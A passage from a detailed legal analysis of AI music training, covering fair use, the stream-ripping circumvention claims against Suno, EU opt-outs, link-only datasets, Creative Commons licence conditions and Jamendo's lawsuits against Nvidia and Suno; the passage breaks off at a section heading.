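Suno can also use section 114(b) in the argument about market harm. It can argue that Congress chose to allow soundalike recordings, so it would be odd if competition from them made the training unlawful. The labels can reply that the section only defines which recordings infringe and does not excuse copying the originals to make soundalikes. They can distinguish Suno from a tribute band, which learns songs by listening to them and does not make millions of copies on a server.

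Both arguments are reasonable, and the section's wording doesn't settle which is right. Congress wrote it in the 1970s, when imitating a record meant hiring musicians. The labels' reading seems slightly better because fair use concerns Suno's copying rather than its customers' songs. Even on that reading, Saylor would have to decide whether to count competition from lawful songs as a harm.

### What the data on displacement shows

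The evidence that generated music has replaced human music is weaker than the labels' complaints or the number of AI songs might suggest. In their second suit, the labels cite a report by Deezer, a French streaming service, that generated tracks made up more than half of its new daily uploads in July 2026. This figure doesn't measure how much people listen to those tracks.

Deezer's earlier estimate for listening was much lower, at only about 0.5% of streams in 2025. It also estimated that up to 70% of those streams were fraudulent, with bots playing the generated tracks to collect royalties. The share may well have grown since. But such fraud is a problem even if a generator has trained only on licensed music, so it is hard to blame all of it on unlicensed training.

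The way streaming services pay also makes displacement difficult to measure. Suppose a service has $400,000 to share among 100 million plays of human songs. If listeners add 5 million plays of generated songs, the same money must cover 105 million plays, and the human songs receive about $381,000. If the 5 million plays instead replace plays of human songs, the human songs receive $380,000. The musicians lose almost the same amount in both cases, although in the first their songs are played as often as before.

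Royalties can therefore fall without any change in demand for human music. It is unclear whether a judge should treat that as harm to the market for a particular recording, since the loss results partly from how the service divides its income. The service could prevent much of the loss by paying less for generated songs or leaving them out of the royalty pool.

Industry figures such as CISAC's forecast and GEMA's total payments do not settle whether generated music replaces the recordings. Any losses are probably largest in background music, where listeners often don't know or care who made a track. Chart hits are probably harder to replace, because fans want a particular singer.

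A streaming service could test whether generated music replaces human recordings by leaving generated tracks out of a random group of listeners' recommendations for a few months. It could then check whether that group played more human music than other listeners. Separate results for sleep playlists, film-style music and current pop would be more useful than one average. The test would measure the effect of generated songs in general. The labels would still have to show how much of that effect came from training on their recordings, because a generator trained entirely on licensed music would also compete with them.

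The expert reports due in January may contain better evidence, since both sides can request data that outsiders do not have. Until then, displacement seems plausible, especially for background music, but nobody has shown it on a large scale. The plaintiffs in *Kadrey* lost because they lacked such evidence, though the labels have had much longer to prepare.

### What a ruling would change for a university lab

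A win for Suno would help the student in Boston a great deal. If a company can copy millions of recordings to sell songs, a university can almost certainly copy 10,000 to classify them by genre. An appeal from Saylor's ruling would go to the First Circuit, whose decisions bind federal courts in Massachusetts, including any that heard the student's case. A lab in California could cite the decision, but judges there would not have to follow it.

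A loss for Suno would not necessarily hurt the student. If Saylor ruled against Suno because generated songs dilute the market for recordings, his reasoning would not apply to a classifier, which makes no songs. A ruling based on lost licence fees would be more worrying, because labels could then argue that a university also deprives them of a fee whenever it trains an analysis tool without paying, even if the tool draws no listeners away from their recordings.

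A university that trains and releases its own song generator would be in a weaker position than the student, whichever way the case went. Its research purpose would still help under the first factor. But other people could use the model to make as many songs as Suno's customers do, so a judge who accepted the dilution theory would probably find much of the same harm.

Neither result would settle whether a lab may post the recordings for other researchers. The labels' case is about a company that kept its training copies private, whereas if a lab shared whole tracks publicly, people could download them instead of buying them.

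American law gives universities some protection while the fair use dispute continues. A court must waive statutory damages for copying by a non-profit educational institution, or by its employees in the course of their work, if they had reasonable grounds to believe the copying was fair use. The usual minimum for 10,000 tracks would otherwise be $7.5 million. An employed researcher training a classifier has good grounds for that belief today. A student who is not an employee may not have the same protection. A future ruling against research copying would also make the belief harder to defend.

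## Does it matter how the music was obtained and shared?

A researcher who trains a classifier on 10,000 tracks will find it harder to convince a court that this is fair use if the tracks came from a pirate site instead of the university library's CDs, even though the classifier learns the same things from either source.

Some people argue that a copy made for a lawful purpose is lawful wherever it came from. When the labels tried to add a claim about YouTube to their lawsuit, Suno's lawyers called it "a gambit to try to evade application of the fair use doctrine", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno admits it obtained YouTube audio to train its AI*.

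Rights holders reply that taking music unlawfully is a separate wrong, or that it bars the copier from relying on an exception. *Bartz v Anthropic* helps them, because Judge Alsup accepted training as fair use but did not excuse Anthropic's pirated library. The company settled for $1.5 billion. Complete Music Update's *Universal and Sony file amended Suno lawsuit* (2026) explains that the labels therefore have a stronger case if they can show that Suno started with pirated recordings.

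Buying a single track instead of ripping it would hardly affect the copyright owner's income. But Suno trained on tens of millions of recordings, which would have cost tens of millions of dollars at a dollar each.

### Lawful access in Europe

The EU's mining exceptions and Britain's section 29A all require lawful access, which is hard to apply to YouTube. A label's official video is freely available online, which normally counts as lawful access, but on a stricter reading listeners have access only to a stream inside YouTube's player. The Munich judges took the stricter view of Suno's stream-ripping, which CMS's *GEMA v. Suno* lists among the background facts.

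The stricter reading is convincing where a technical lock protects the music, since EU law protects such locks separately. It is less convincing where the only obstacle is a sentence in a website's terms, because it would let any site cancel the exception by contract. Article 7 of the directive prevents this for university research but does not cover the general exception in Article 4. A term that forbids mining might therefore bind a streaming company but not a university.

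Researchers can't always tell who uploaded a track. Advocate General Szpunar's advice excludes plainly illegal sources, which suggests that a lab might be excused for reasonably mistaking a fan's upload for an official one. No court has yet decided this point for music.

### Access controls and copy controls

In the United States, section 1201 of the Copyright Act covers getting around technical locks, and it treats locks that control access to a work differently from locks that only prevent copying.

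| | Access control | Copy control |
|---|---|---|
| Example | A password that people need before a song will play | A measure that lets people play a song but not save it |
| Getting round it | Prohibited | Not prohibited by section 1201, though the copy may still infringe |
| Supplying tools to get round it | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The labels say that Suno circumvented YouTube's "rolling cipher", which they describe as an access control. Suno replies that the cipher must be a copy control, because anyone can watch YouTube, and that section 1201 does not forbid circumventing copy controls.

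In August 2026, Judge Dennis Saylor let the labels add the claim. His *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' First Motion to Amend the Complaint* (Saylor, 2026) drew on earlier cases in which courts treated DVD encryption as an access control, even though anyone with a licensed player can watch a DVD. Saylor wrote that, by Suno's reasoning, the encryption would stop being an access control if studios gave away a player with every disc.

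Suno had relied on a case about printers, in which the court compared the technical measure at issue to a lock on the back door of a house whose front door was open. Saylor thought the comparison failed on the facts the labels alleged, because nobody had suggested a ready way to reach the recordings except through YouTube's player.

Another precedent might help Suno. A New York court held that someone who borrowed a valid password had not circumvented an access control, because they had used it rather than bypassed it. Saylor said it was not yet clear whether Suno's software used YouTube's measure in an authorised way or bypassed it. Saylor's ruling therefore means only that the claim is plausible.

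The free-player comparison is a good answer to the argument that a free service cannot control access. But it leaves few measures in streaming that count only as copy controls, because a measure that stops people saving a song usually also determines how they can play it. If every such measure counts as an access control, Congress's choice not to ban the circumvention of copy controls would have very little effect on streamed music.

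Other judges have also let these claims continue without deciding who is right. In April, Hellerstein (2026), in *Order and Opinion Denying Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, allowed Sony's claim against Udio and said Udio could renew its arguments once there was more evidence. MLex's *US judge sustains DMCA circumvention claim against Udio by independent musicians* (2026) reports that in May the same judge allowed a claim that covers Spotify as well as YouTube. Loeb & Loeb's *Justice v. Suno* (2026) reports that a similar claim by independent artists against Suno has also survived.

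An appeal court may clarify the law first. Yout, a stream-ripping service, sued the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) to establish that its software was legal, and lost in 2022. Its appeal is before the Second Circuit, which covers New York. *Yout and RIAA Clash in Court Over YouTube's Alleged Copyright Barriers* (Van der Sar, 2025) reports the RIAA's argument that Yout confuses a right to watch a stream with a right to download the file. Suno and Udio filed a brief in October 2025, arguing that the lower court had failed to separate access from copying (Complete Music Update, 2025). The Second Circuit does not seem to have ruled by early December 2026. Its decision would bind the judge in Udio's case but not Judge Saylor in Massachusetts.

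A request to keep out is not an access control. Many websites have a robots.txt file, which lists the parts that automated visitors should not collect. Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI* reports that in December 2025 a New York judge held that ignoring such a file is not circumvention. The judge compared the file to a sign asking visitors to "keep off the grass", as quoted in Chambers' *DMCA Section 1201 Claims*. A system that recognises and blocks bots is different. In *Reddit v. SerpApi*, the court compared one to a door that opens for residents when it recognises their faces, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC* (2026).

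### What Suno admits and disputes

On 1 September 2026 Suno admitted in its answer to the labels' amended complaint that it had obtained audio from YouTube to use as training data. It again pleaded fair use and added two defences to the circumvention claim. According to Music Business Worldwide, Suno argues that "one or more" of the labels lack standing under the US Constitution, meaning they have not suffered the kind of harm that would let them sue. It also argues that they are not injured persons under the statute.

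Suno may be objecting because YouTube, rather than the labels, built the lock. But the lock protected the labels' recordings, and they can argue that they lost control over copies they would have charged for. The *Reddit* court rejected a related argument. It held that a copyright owner need not have authorised the particular measure, as long as it had broadly authorised measures of that kind. That decision concerned authority rather than standing, so it helps the labels only indirectly.

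Saylor has not ruled on standing or on whether Suno broke section 1201. The deadline for gathering evidence on the claim was 20 November. The music publisher Reservoir sued Suno in October over 1,050 compositions, also alleging stream-ripping, according to PayAuthors' *Reservoir also sues Suno over 1,050 compositions* (2026).

Suno's own terms of August 2026 forbid users to obtain its outputs by "recording or stream ripping".

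Statutory damages under section 1201 run from $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. For the 560 recordings in the first case, at one act each, the maximum would be $1.4 million, compared with $84 million for wilful copyright infringement. The claim matters mainly because American courts have generally not accepted fair use as a defence to circumvention, so Suno could still be liable for circumventing YouTube's protections even if its training is found to be fair use.

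Even the minimum damages for ripping 10,000 tracks could cost a university $2 million, and a court must waive them only if the university had no reason to believe it was breaking the law. Current exemptions let university researchers bypass the locks on e-books and films for text and data mining, under strict conditions, but no equivalent exemption covers music.

### Terms of service as contracts

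YouTube's terms of service also prohibit stream-ripping, according to the labels' filing, reported in Bloomberg Law's *Record Labels Ask to Add 'Stream Ripping' Claim in AI Music Suit* (2025). Unlike copyright, a contract binds only the people who agreed to it, so normally only YouTube could sue over a breach, not the label whose song the user saved. YouTube would also have to prove its loss, because there are no fixed damages per song for breach of contract.

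American copyright law sometimes blocks a claim for breach of a website's terms. The lyrics website Genius sued Google for allegedly copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms, but in 2022 the Second Circuit held that copyright law displaced the claim. Genius could not sue for copyright infringement instead, because it did not own the copyright in the lyrics.

Terms of service can also give permission. In *Richardson v. Townsquare Media, Inc*, a New York trial judge held that YouTube's terms allowed a music website to embed a YouTube interview, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center. Schmahl notes in Gearnews that Google relies on YouTube's terms to justify its own AI models. Google might therefore have a contractual right to train on a song that Suno could not lawfully download from the same page. That right would not help Google if the uploader didn't own the song.

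### How owners opt out in the EU

Even a company with lawful access must respect opt-outs if it relies on Article 4. To opt out under Article 4(3) of the directive, owners must reserve their rights expressly and "in an appropriate manner", such as by machine-readable means for material on public websites.

Courts have disagreed about what form an opt-out from data mining must take. *AI And The Redefinition Of Law In Code* (Gauci, 2025) compares two rulings from autumn 2024. The Hamburg Regional Court suggested that a clear notice in ordinary language could be enough. The Amsterdam District Court, in a dispute over news publishers' feeds, required a technical measure, such as metadata or tags. The Hamburg appeal court has since moved closer to the Amsterdam court's position. It disregarded a photo agency's written ban because the software of 2021 could not interpret it.

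On that reasoning, the answer depends on when the copying took place. Companies can now easily use language models to interpret a sentence such as "no AI training on these songs", so the same notice might bind a company that collected music in 2026.

Gauci would require machine-readable notices on the open web but accept ordinary language on sites that restrict access, and warns that a purely technical rule would favour large publishers. This concern is realistic for music, because a singer who sells albums through someone else's website usually cannot change its code and so depends on the site's operator to offer an opt-out.

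Most machine-readable notices also apply to a website rather than a song. If a label's robots.txt file blocks AI crawlers from its own site, a crawler may still find the single on a video site where a fan uploaded it, the lyrics on a forum, or a preview on a shop's site, without ever encountering the label's notice. The label may still have validly reserved its rights, but the developer will not find out by checking the pages it copies from. Tags inside an audio file can stay with it when it is copied, but converting the file often removes them.

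An official register, which Creative Commons supports, could attach the opt-out to the song itself. Ripped files often lack the codes that identify a recording, so developers would have to recognise songs by their sound. The labels have searched Suno's training data this way, which suggests a large company could do the same before training.

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act also requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content and have a copyright policy that includes identifying and respecting opt-outs under Article 4(3) of the Copyright Directive. A robots.txt file, which an American judge compared to a lawn sign, can therefore have legal force in the EU.

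A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how providers can meet these duties. Companies that sign it promise to follow robots.txt, exclude known piracy sites and avoid bypassing technical locks when they crawl the web. On Gauci's reading of the code, they are also expected to detect opt-outs written in ordinary language as well as technical ones.

These rules may not apply to every music company. The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and a model that only makes songs may not qualify. If it doesn't, the company would still have to respect opt-outs under copyright law, but it would not have to publish the summary that might help a songwriter discover a violation.

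### Sharing data without the audio

Researchers have found several ways to share a music dataset without distributing the songs.

| Dataset | What it shares | What people cannot do with it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Million Song Dataset | Computed features, such as tempo and loudness, for a million songs | Try a new way of measuring the audio |
| musiXmatch | Counts of common words in each song's lyrics | Study rhyme or anything else that depends on word order |
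| AudioSet | Labels, computed features and YouTube links for about two million short clips of sound, including music | Listen to the clips |
| MusicCaps | Written descriptions of 5,521 music clips from AudioSet | Check a description against the music |
| LAION-DISCO-12M | YouTube links and metadata for 12 million tracks | Train a model on the sound |

Word counts are the safest of these because nobody can reconstruct the lyrics from them. They are enough to test whether sad words have become more common, but not to study how a songwriter builds a verse. Simple computed features are usually safe as well. *DISCO-10M* (2023) offers a newer kind of feature called embeddings, which are lists of numbers produced by a trained model. Software can use them to find songs that sound alike.

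Publishing links carries more risk than publishing word counts, but less than publishing audio. In the EU, people can generally link to songs that the copyright owner has made freely available online. Knowingly linking to an infringing upload can infringe copyright, and courts presume that people who link for profit know the upload is infringing.

American law is less settled. Under the Ninth Circuit's "server test", a website directly infringes by displaying a picture only if it hosts the file. In 2026, the Second Circuit avoided deciding whether to adopt the test, according to Proskauer's *Second Circuit Sidesteps Server Test in Embedded Video Copyright Ruling* (2026). Publishing links could still amount to helping other people infringe. The Supreme Court limited this liability for internet providers in 2026, as Law360's *The Biggest Copyright Rulings Of 2026* (2026) reports, and compilers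 of links may try to rely on its reasoning.

None of this protects the person who downloads the songs. A company that uses LAION-DISCO-12M needs a legal basis for the copies and may also face a claim under section 1201. YouTubers are suing ByteDance, TikTok's owner, for allegedly scraping millions of videos to train its models. Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit* reports that a California judge let the case continue in October, finding it plausible that ByteDance had circumvented at least some of YouTube's protections.

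A list of links mostly moves the liability from the compiler to the user. It can also increase the number of legally doubtful copies. If a lab shares only links to the MusicCaps clips with 100 other labs, each has to find its own way to save the audio. None of them would need to download anything from YouTube if the first lab could lawfully share the clips on a restricted server.

Links also stop working, as Stamatiadis and colleagues note of AudioSet and the Million Song Dataset. If 5% of the remaining MusicCaps clips disappeared each year, about 4,270 of the original 5,521 would be left after five years. A lab starting then would be testing its software on a different set of clips, so its scores would not be directly comparable with older ones. The losses are also unlikely to be random, since owners have more reason to remove unauthorised copies of hits than of obscure recordings.

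### The Atlantic's investigation and Sleeping-DISCO 9M

In June 2026 The Atlantic published an investigation by Alex Reisner into four music datasets that AI developers were sharing. The datasets together listed more than 21 million recordings, and people had downloaded each one several thousand times, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Four music datasets holding millions of tracks are being shared*. LAION says it released the largest, LAION-DISCO-12M, for research and warns against using it commercially.

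The investigation linked only Google and Stability AI to any of the four datasets. Both had used the Free Music Archive, the only one of the four that contained audio. Nobody outside the industry knows which companies, if any, trained on the two largest.

The Atlantic also let musicians search the datasets for their own songs. Interspace Music's *The Atlantic Launches AI Watchdog Tool to Check Songs in Training Data* notes that a song in the results may never have been used for training. It also notes that a song missing from the results may be in another dataset. Some songs appear more than once, so the datasets contain fewer than 21 million different songs.

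The second-largest dataset was Sleeping-DISCO 9M. Ahmed, Radonjic and Rabby (2025) made it by collecting song information from Genius and matching it to YouTube videos. They wanted to give people who build music generators an open dataset of famous songs, including music by Maroon 5 and Shakira. The dataset covered 648,118 artists and about 444,000 hours of linked audio.

Ahmed and colleagues wrote that they collected the data "for research and scientific purposes under European law". This is a weak defence because Article 3 covers research organisations, and only one of the three authors listed a university affiliation. That author's role was to help with the writing and give feedback. The team also bypassed Genius's protection against automated visitors, which makes it harder to claim lawful access.

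The public version of the dataset left out the lyrics, but the researchers offered to share them with academics after checking the intended use. They cited Genius's exclusive rights as the reason for withholding the lyrics. But those rights usually belong to songwriters and their publishers, so neither the researchers nor Genius could solve the problem just by trusting the recipient. The dataset's CC BY-NC-ND licence also gave nobody any rights in the songs the dataset linked to.

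Some of the links were also wrong. Software matched songs to videos by comparing titles, and one of the paper's four examples pairs "Messing With My Head" by Ashwin Mentoor with the same singer's cover of "Ghost Of Me". That match scored 0.78 for similarity, slightly higher than a correct match at 0.77. A user who trusted the list would attach one song's details to another song's audio, and might ask the wrong songwriter for permission.

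After the investigation, the Sleeping AI Research Collective removed the dataset, and the paper disappeared too, according to Interspace Music's *AI Music Dataset Withdrawn as Copyright Lawsuits Against Suno, Udio Advance*. The collective blamed public controversy and doxing (the publication of people's private details), which it said had put the authors' safety at risk. It denied that the dataset had hosted, indexed or distributed copyrighted media. A list of links need not host any media, but the denial of indexing is hard to reconcile with the authors' description of a "metadata and hyperlink dataset".

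The collective also said that nobody had ever trained a generative model on the data. It could know this about its own work, but not about what other people did with the list, which had been downloaded thousands of times. Those copies may still be in use, and each link works until YouTube or the uploader takes the video down.

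## What Creative Commons licences require of those who train, and the duty to credit

Unlike a list of YouTube links, a Creative Commons (CC) licence gives people permission to copy the songs it covers, on certain conditions. Its drafters wrote those conditions for people who share and remix music, and developers, researchers and musicians disagree about how far they apply to training. Jamendo, which hosts openly licensed music, is now asking a Californian court to enforce the conditions against the chip company Nvidia.

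### What the licence asks for

All six CC licences contain the BY condition, which applies when somebody shares a work with the public. Under the version 4.0 text published by Creative Commons, they must keep the following details if the musician supplied them:

- the name of the creator and anyone else the musician wants credited, in any reasonable form they ask for, including a pseudonym
- a copyright notice
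- a notice that refers to the licence
- a notice that refers to its disclaimer of warranties
- a link to the work, as far as is reasonably practicable

They must also say whether they changed the work, keep any record of earlier changes, and name the licence and include its text or a link to it. The title isn't on this list, but version 3.0, which many older tracks still carry, requires it.

People can meet the attribution conditions "in any reasonable manner based on the medium, means, and context". The licence gives the example of linking to a page that holds the details. Musicians can ask to have their names removed. Anyone who breaks the terms loses the licence automatically, but gets it back by fixing the mistake within 30 days of discovering it.

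The SA and ND conditions depend on what counts as "adapted material". This is a changed version of the original that needs the owner's permission, such as a remix or a new arrangement. Converting a file to another format never creates adapted material. Cutting out a clip probably doesn't either, because the licence separately lets people share a work "in part". Setting a track to moving pictures always creates adapted material, which matters to anyone compiling a dataset of videos with music.

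### When the conditions bind a trainer

The conditions of a Creative Commons licence bind only people who need permission to use the work. If an exception such as fair use covers a use, the licence "does not apply".

Suppose a company copies a BY-NC track to train a song generator. In Japan, Article 30-4 probably covers the copying, so the NC condition has no effect. In Germany, the general mining exception covers at least the preparation of the data, if the company had lawful access and the owner hasn't opted out. In the UK, no exception covers commercial training, so the company needs the licence, and the NC condition rules out this use. In the US, whether the company needs the licence depends on fair use.

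An exception can also cover one step but not the next. A university in Barcelona can mine the track under Article 3 without following the licence conditions, but it has to follow them if it posts the recording for others.

The table shows what each condition requires where no exception applies.

| Condition | Private training copies | Published dataset of songs | Published model or generated song |
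|---|---|---|---|
| BY | No credit needed | Credit for each track | Credit if it contains protected parts of the song |
| NC | Non-commercial purposes only | Non-commercial purposes only | Non-commercial purposes only, if it contains protected parts |
| SA | No effect | The same licence for adapted tracks | The same licence if it is an adaptation |
| ND | Adaptations allowed | Unadapted tracks and excerpts only | Not allowed if it is an adaptation |

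The BY, SA and ND conditions apply only when somebody publicly shares the work or an adaptation of it, as Creative Commons explains in its guidance on AI training, so they have no effect on private copies. The London company could therefore train on a BY track without crediting anyone, provided it kept its copies private and released a model that had not memorised the song.

**NC** is the only condition that limits private copying. The licence defines non-commercial as "not primarily intended for or directed towards commercial advantage or monetary compensation", so the purpose of the use matters more than who the user is. In 2018 an American appeals court held that schools could pay FedEx to photocopy BY-NC-SA teaching materials because the schools' purpose was non-commercial. By the same reasoning, a university could probably rent a commercial cloud service to train on NC music.

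If a company later sells the university's model, the NonCommercial (NC) condition applies to that sale only if the weights contain protected parts of the songs. Creative Commons suggests that cautious developers keep every stage non-commercial, from the first copy to the release of the model, but says this is probably stricter than the law requires.

**SA** is the hardest condition to apply to a model. It covers only adaptations, and a model that has memorised a song may be a copy instead. If the model is an adaptation, the developer must release it under the song's licence. A model adapted from both BY-SA and BY-NC-SA songs would then need two contradictory licences, because one allows commercial use and the other forbids it.

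Szkalej and Senftleben (2024), in *Mapping the Impact of Share Alike/Copyleft Licensing on Machine Learning*, attribute much of this uncertainty to how the licences define adapted material and technical modification. If turning songs into model weights is a technical modification, it creates no adapted material and the ShareAlike condition does not apply. That reading seems strained, because nobody can play weights as they would play a converted file.

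ShareAlike (SA) has a clearer effect on European databases. If a lab copies a substantial part of a BY-NC-SA database into its own database, and has database rights in that database, the licence treats the lab's database as adapted material. If the lab publishes it, it must use the same licence, although the individual songs keep their own licences.

A person who generates a song may also be unable to put it under any CC licence because, as ERCIM News points out, music made without enough human input has no copyright to license. If the song contains protected parts of an earlier one, those parts would still belong to the earlier song's owner.

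**ND** lets people make adaptations but not share them, according to the Creative Commons BY-ND licence. A team could strip the vocals from an ND track for its own experiments but could not publish the result. The guidance on AI training is stricter than the licence and tells cautious developers to leave out ND music altogether.

### Creative Commons' advice, and other views

Musicians sometimes choose NC or ND licences hoping to keep their songs out of training data. Creative Commons' *Understanding CC Licenses and AI Training* (2025) calls this ineffective, because copyright often permits training anyway. The organisation reviewed its advice in September 2026 and still recommends the most flexible licence that suits the musician. Its *CC License Guidance* adds that the only way to guarantee that no AI system uses a work is not to share it.

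That advice fits Japan well but Britain poorly, because in Britain an NC condition does stop a company from training on a song. The University of Aberdeen's *Creative Commons Licenses and GenAI* suggests that authors assume training needs permission, because if it doesn't, they can't prevent it. This is sensible for a musician who would mind commercial training, but NC also excludes a café owner or small film-maker whom the musician might have welcomed.

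Szkalej and Senftleben set out two policy options for supporters of ShareAlike. They can accept that copyright exceptions override the licences, which leaves ShareAlike with little effect on AI. Or they can use the EU's opt-out to require permission again, and grant it through a new licence that extends ShareAlike to models and their outputs.

An opt-out alone would do little to protect a BY-SA song, because the existing licence already permits private copying for any purpose. A new licence wouldn't undo the permissions musicians have already granted for released songs, because CC licences are irrevocable. It would also have no force in Japan, where owners can't opt out.

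Creative Commons has decided against rewriting its licences. Its *Update on CC Signals* (2026) explains that the licences cover only copyright and related rights, and that the Creative Commons community is divided. Some members think any control beyond copyright betrays the open movement, while others think such control is essential.

Creative Commons is developing a separate system called CC signals. In the June 2025 draft, owners could attach up to two of four requests to a file, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). One was a request for credit, which meant at least citing the training dataset. Many people replied that requests without enforcement would change little. *From Signals to Infrastructure* (Creative Commons, 2026) therefore makes credit a requirement and describes a planned legal tool that would let archives set terms for access to whole collections. Heavy commercial users might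 face more conditions, and public-interest uses would face none. Creative Commons was still looking for pilot users in 2026, so no music dataset can rely on the tool yet.

### Infringement or breach of contract

An owner's remedy for a broken licence term depends on the kind of term. If the term is a condition of the permission, breaking it can make the copying an infringement, for which the owner can seek an injunction and damages under copyright law. Breaking a separate promise is only a breach of contract, and a musician who gives songs away may struggle to prove a financial loss.

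In the leading American case, *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, Robert Jacobsen managed free software for controlling model trains. Its licence let people copy and change the software provided that they kept the credits and marked their changes. Matthew Katzer's company put some of the files into a commercial product without doing so. The trial judge treated the terms as promises, but in 2008 the Federal Circuit, a US appeals court, held that they were conditions, relying partly on the words "provided that". It also recognised that credit can have economic value even when the software is free.

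The CC licences have similar wording. They make permission "expressly" subject to the BY and SA conditions, and under the NC licences the permission itself covers only non-commercial use. A company that copies an NC-licensed song for commercial training is therefore probably infringing copyright unless an exception applies.

In 2010, a second appeals court added a limit in a case about the game World of Warcraft. It held that breaching a licence counts as infringement only if the user also does something that copyright reserves to the owner, such as copying. If a lab credits a song properly but breaks an unrelated rule on the website, the owner has at most a contract claim.

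### *Jamendo v Nvidia*

The MTG-Jamendo dataset contains more than 55,000 full tracks by about 3,500 artists. Jamendo and the Music Technology Group at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona created it around 2019 to help researchers build software that labels music by genre, instrument and mood. The licence terms vary between parts of the dataset.

| Part | Who claims the rights | Terms |
|---|---|---|
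| Songs and recordings | The artists, with Jamendo holding exclusive commercial rights in some | The CC licence each artist chose |
| Tags and other metadata | Jamendo | CC BY-NC-SA 4.0 |
| Selection and arrangement of the tracks | Jamendo | Non-commercial, according to Jamendo |

A notice with the dataset also limits it to "non-commercial research and academic use" and requires Jamendo's written permission for any other use. This is narrower than BY-NC-SA, which would let a hobbyist use the metadata for fun. Creative Commons does not let owners describe a work as CC-licensed if they add such restrictions.

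Jamendo sued Nvidia in California on 22 June 2026. According to Music Business Worldwide, Jamendo says Nvidia's papers list the dataset as training material for two models: Fugatto, which generates and alters sounds, and Audio Flamingo, which answers questions about them. Nvidia had described its training data as "exclusively comprised of open source data".

Jamendo and Nvidia discussed a licence from March 2024 to June 2025. Jamendo then sent Nvidia an invoice for €289 a track, or about €16.1 million for 55,600 tracks, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *英伟达被诉未经授权用数万首音乐训练AI模型* (2026). Nvidia replied that the two companies had never had a contract.

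Jamendo withdrew the lawsuit on 9 October and filed a new one three days later. PayAuthors' *Jamendo refiles its copyright suit against NVIDIA* (2026) lists six claims: two for copyright infringement, two for breach of the CC licence and the website's terms, one for unjust enrichment and one for unfair competition. Jamendo wants an injunction, the destruction of copies, and at least €17.8 million or statutory damages. Nvidia had not responded to the new complaint by 17 October.

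A court in Ghent is hearing a related claim for about €16 million against Nvidia's Belgian subsidiary. In June it rejected the subsidiary's objection to its jurisdiction, and it plans to hear oral argument on 24 June 2027.

Jamendo's claim over the selection and tags looks difficult. It must show that it made original choices, and it says its staff review and correct the tags by hand. But according to the dataset's public description, the people who uploaded the music supplied the tags. Even if Jamendo owns a valid copyright in the selection and tags, Nvidia may argue that its models learned from the sound and not from Jamendo's arrangement of the collection.

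The claim over individual tracks is stronger but narrower. It covers only songs for which Jamendo has exclusive rights and the artist chose a non-commercial (NC) licence, because artists who chose BY or BY-SA have already allowed commercial copying.

Nvidia can't defeat either copyright claim by denying that it had a contract, because without the licence it has no permission and would need fair use. If a judge found fair use, the claim for breach of the CC licence should fail too, because the licence would not apply. The claim about the website's terms might survive, but only if Nvidia got the music from that website. A judge could also treat the two models differently, because Audio Flamingo is closer to a genre classifier than to a song generator.

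Jamendo may be unable to recover statutory damages for the dataset itself. US law generally bars them when the infringement began before the owner registered the copyright, and Jamendo registered the dataset on 17 June 2026, years after publishing it.

### The suit against Suno

Jamendo brought similar claims against Suno in Massachusetts on 29 June. Jamendo's *Complaint for Copyright Infringement* (2026) relies on a table that listed about 919 hours of audio from Jamendo. The table was published with Bark, an audio model that Suno released in 2023. The listed audio is roughly a quarter of the length of MTG-Jamendo, so Suno may have used only part of the dataset or another collection from the site. Jamendo also says in the complaint that it sent Suno an invoice and that Suno acknowledged it but did not pay.

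The complaint is careless in places. It calls the licence BY-NC-SA in one place and BY-NC in others, and at one point wrongly names Fugatto and Audio Flamingo as Suno's models.

Jamendo dropped its case against Suno on 13 August, about six weeks after filing it and before Suno had answered. Jamendo gave no reason and kept the right to sue again, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Jamendo drops its copyright infringement lawsuit against Suno*. ABC Bourse's *Winamp Group accélère ses actions aux États-Unis contre NVIDIA* (2026) reported that in early September Jamendo's parent company was preparing a new complaint.

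### Credit that the law requires without a licence

A researcher who relies on an exception may still have to credit the musicians. Britain's section 29A requires a "sufficient acknowledgement" to accompany each copy, unless this is impossible for practical or other reasons. Under British law, that means identifying the work by its title or another description, and normally naming its author. The duty applies to the copy itself, so a student in London should keep a track list with the files even if nobody else will ever see them. This is easy for CDs from the library but may be impossible for thousands of unlabelled clips. The EU's Article 3 contains no such duty.

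Moral rights are another source of the duty to credit. They let authors claim authorship of their work and object to harmful changes, even after selling the copyright. CC licences waive these rights only as far as necessary for people to use the work as the licence permits. Private training doesn't hide authorship from the public, so moral rights matter mostly when someone publishes a song without naming its composer. They give musicians little help in the United States, where the federal statute on moral rights covers only visual art.

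Section 1202 of the US Copyright Act protects names, titles and licence notices attached to a work. Removing them intentionally and without authority is unlawful if the person knows or should know that doing so will help or hide an infringement. In October 2026 a music company accused Anthropic of pirating songs to train Claude and removing this information from them, according to Law360's *Music Co. Accuses Anthropic Of Training Claude On Catalog*.

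Such claims may fail if the training is fair use. In *Kadrey v Meta*, Judge Chhabria rejected the authors' section 1202 claim because the training was fair use, so Meta had no infringement to hide. The rule is more dangerous for someone who publishes a dataset without permission. Damages start at $2,500 per violation, so stripping the credits from 55,000 tracks could cost at least $137.5 million. A compiler who saves the tags in a separate file before converting the audio has a good defence against any accusation of intent.

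### Crediting 55,000 tracks

MUSAN, a 2015 collection of music, speech and noise, is a simple model for giving credit. It groups the recordings by source and has a licence file in each folder, so anyone who copies a folder also copies the credits.

A compiler could do the same for a collection the size of MTG-Jamendo, with one row per track. This row is invented:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| File | 0012345.mp3 |
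| Artist and title | Ana Soler, "Night Tram" |
| Source | Link to the track's page |
| Notices | © 2014 Ana Soler, with any disclaimer she supplied |
| Licence | CC BY-NC 3.0, with a link |
| Changes | Cut to 30 seconds |

At 200 bytes a row, the whole file would take up about 11 megabytes, far less than the audio. Printed at 50 rows to a page, it would fill 1,100 pages, but that length is reasonable for a dataset because anyone with an audio file can search for its row. Another lab that shares only the bossa nova tracks can keep the matching rows and delete the rest.

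The work is mostly in collecting the details needed for credit early. A compiler who saves only the audio may have to identify thousands of tracks later, after some of the original pages have disappeared.

### Credit for a model or a generated song

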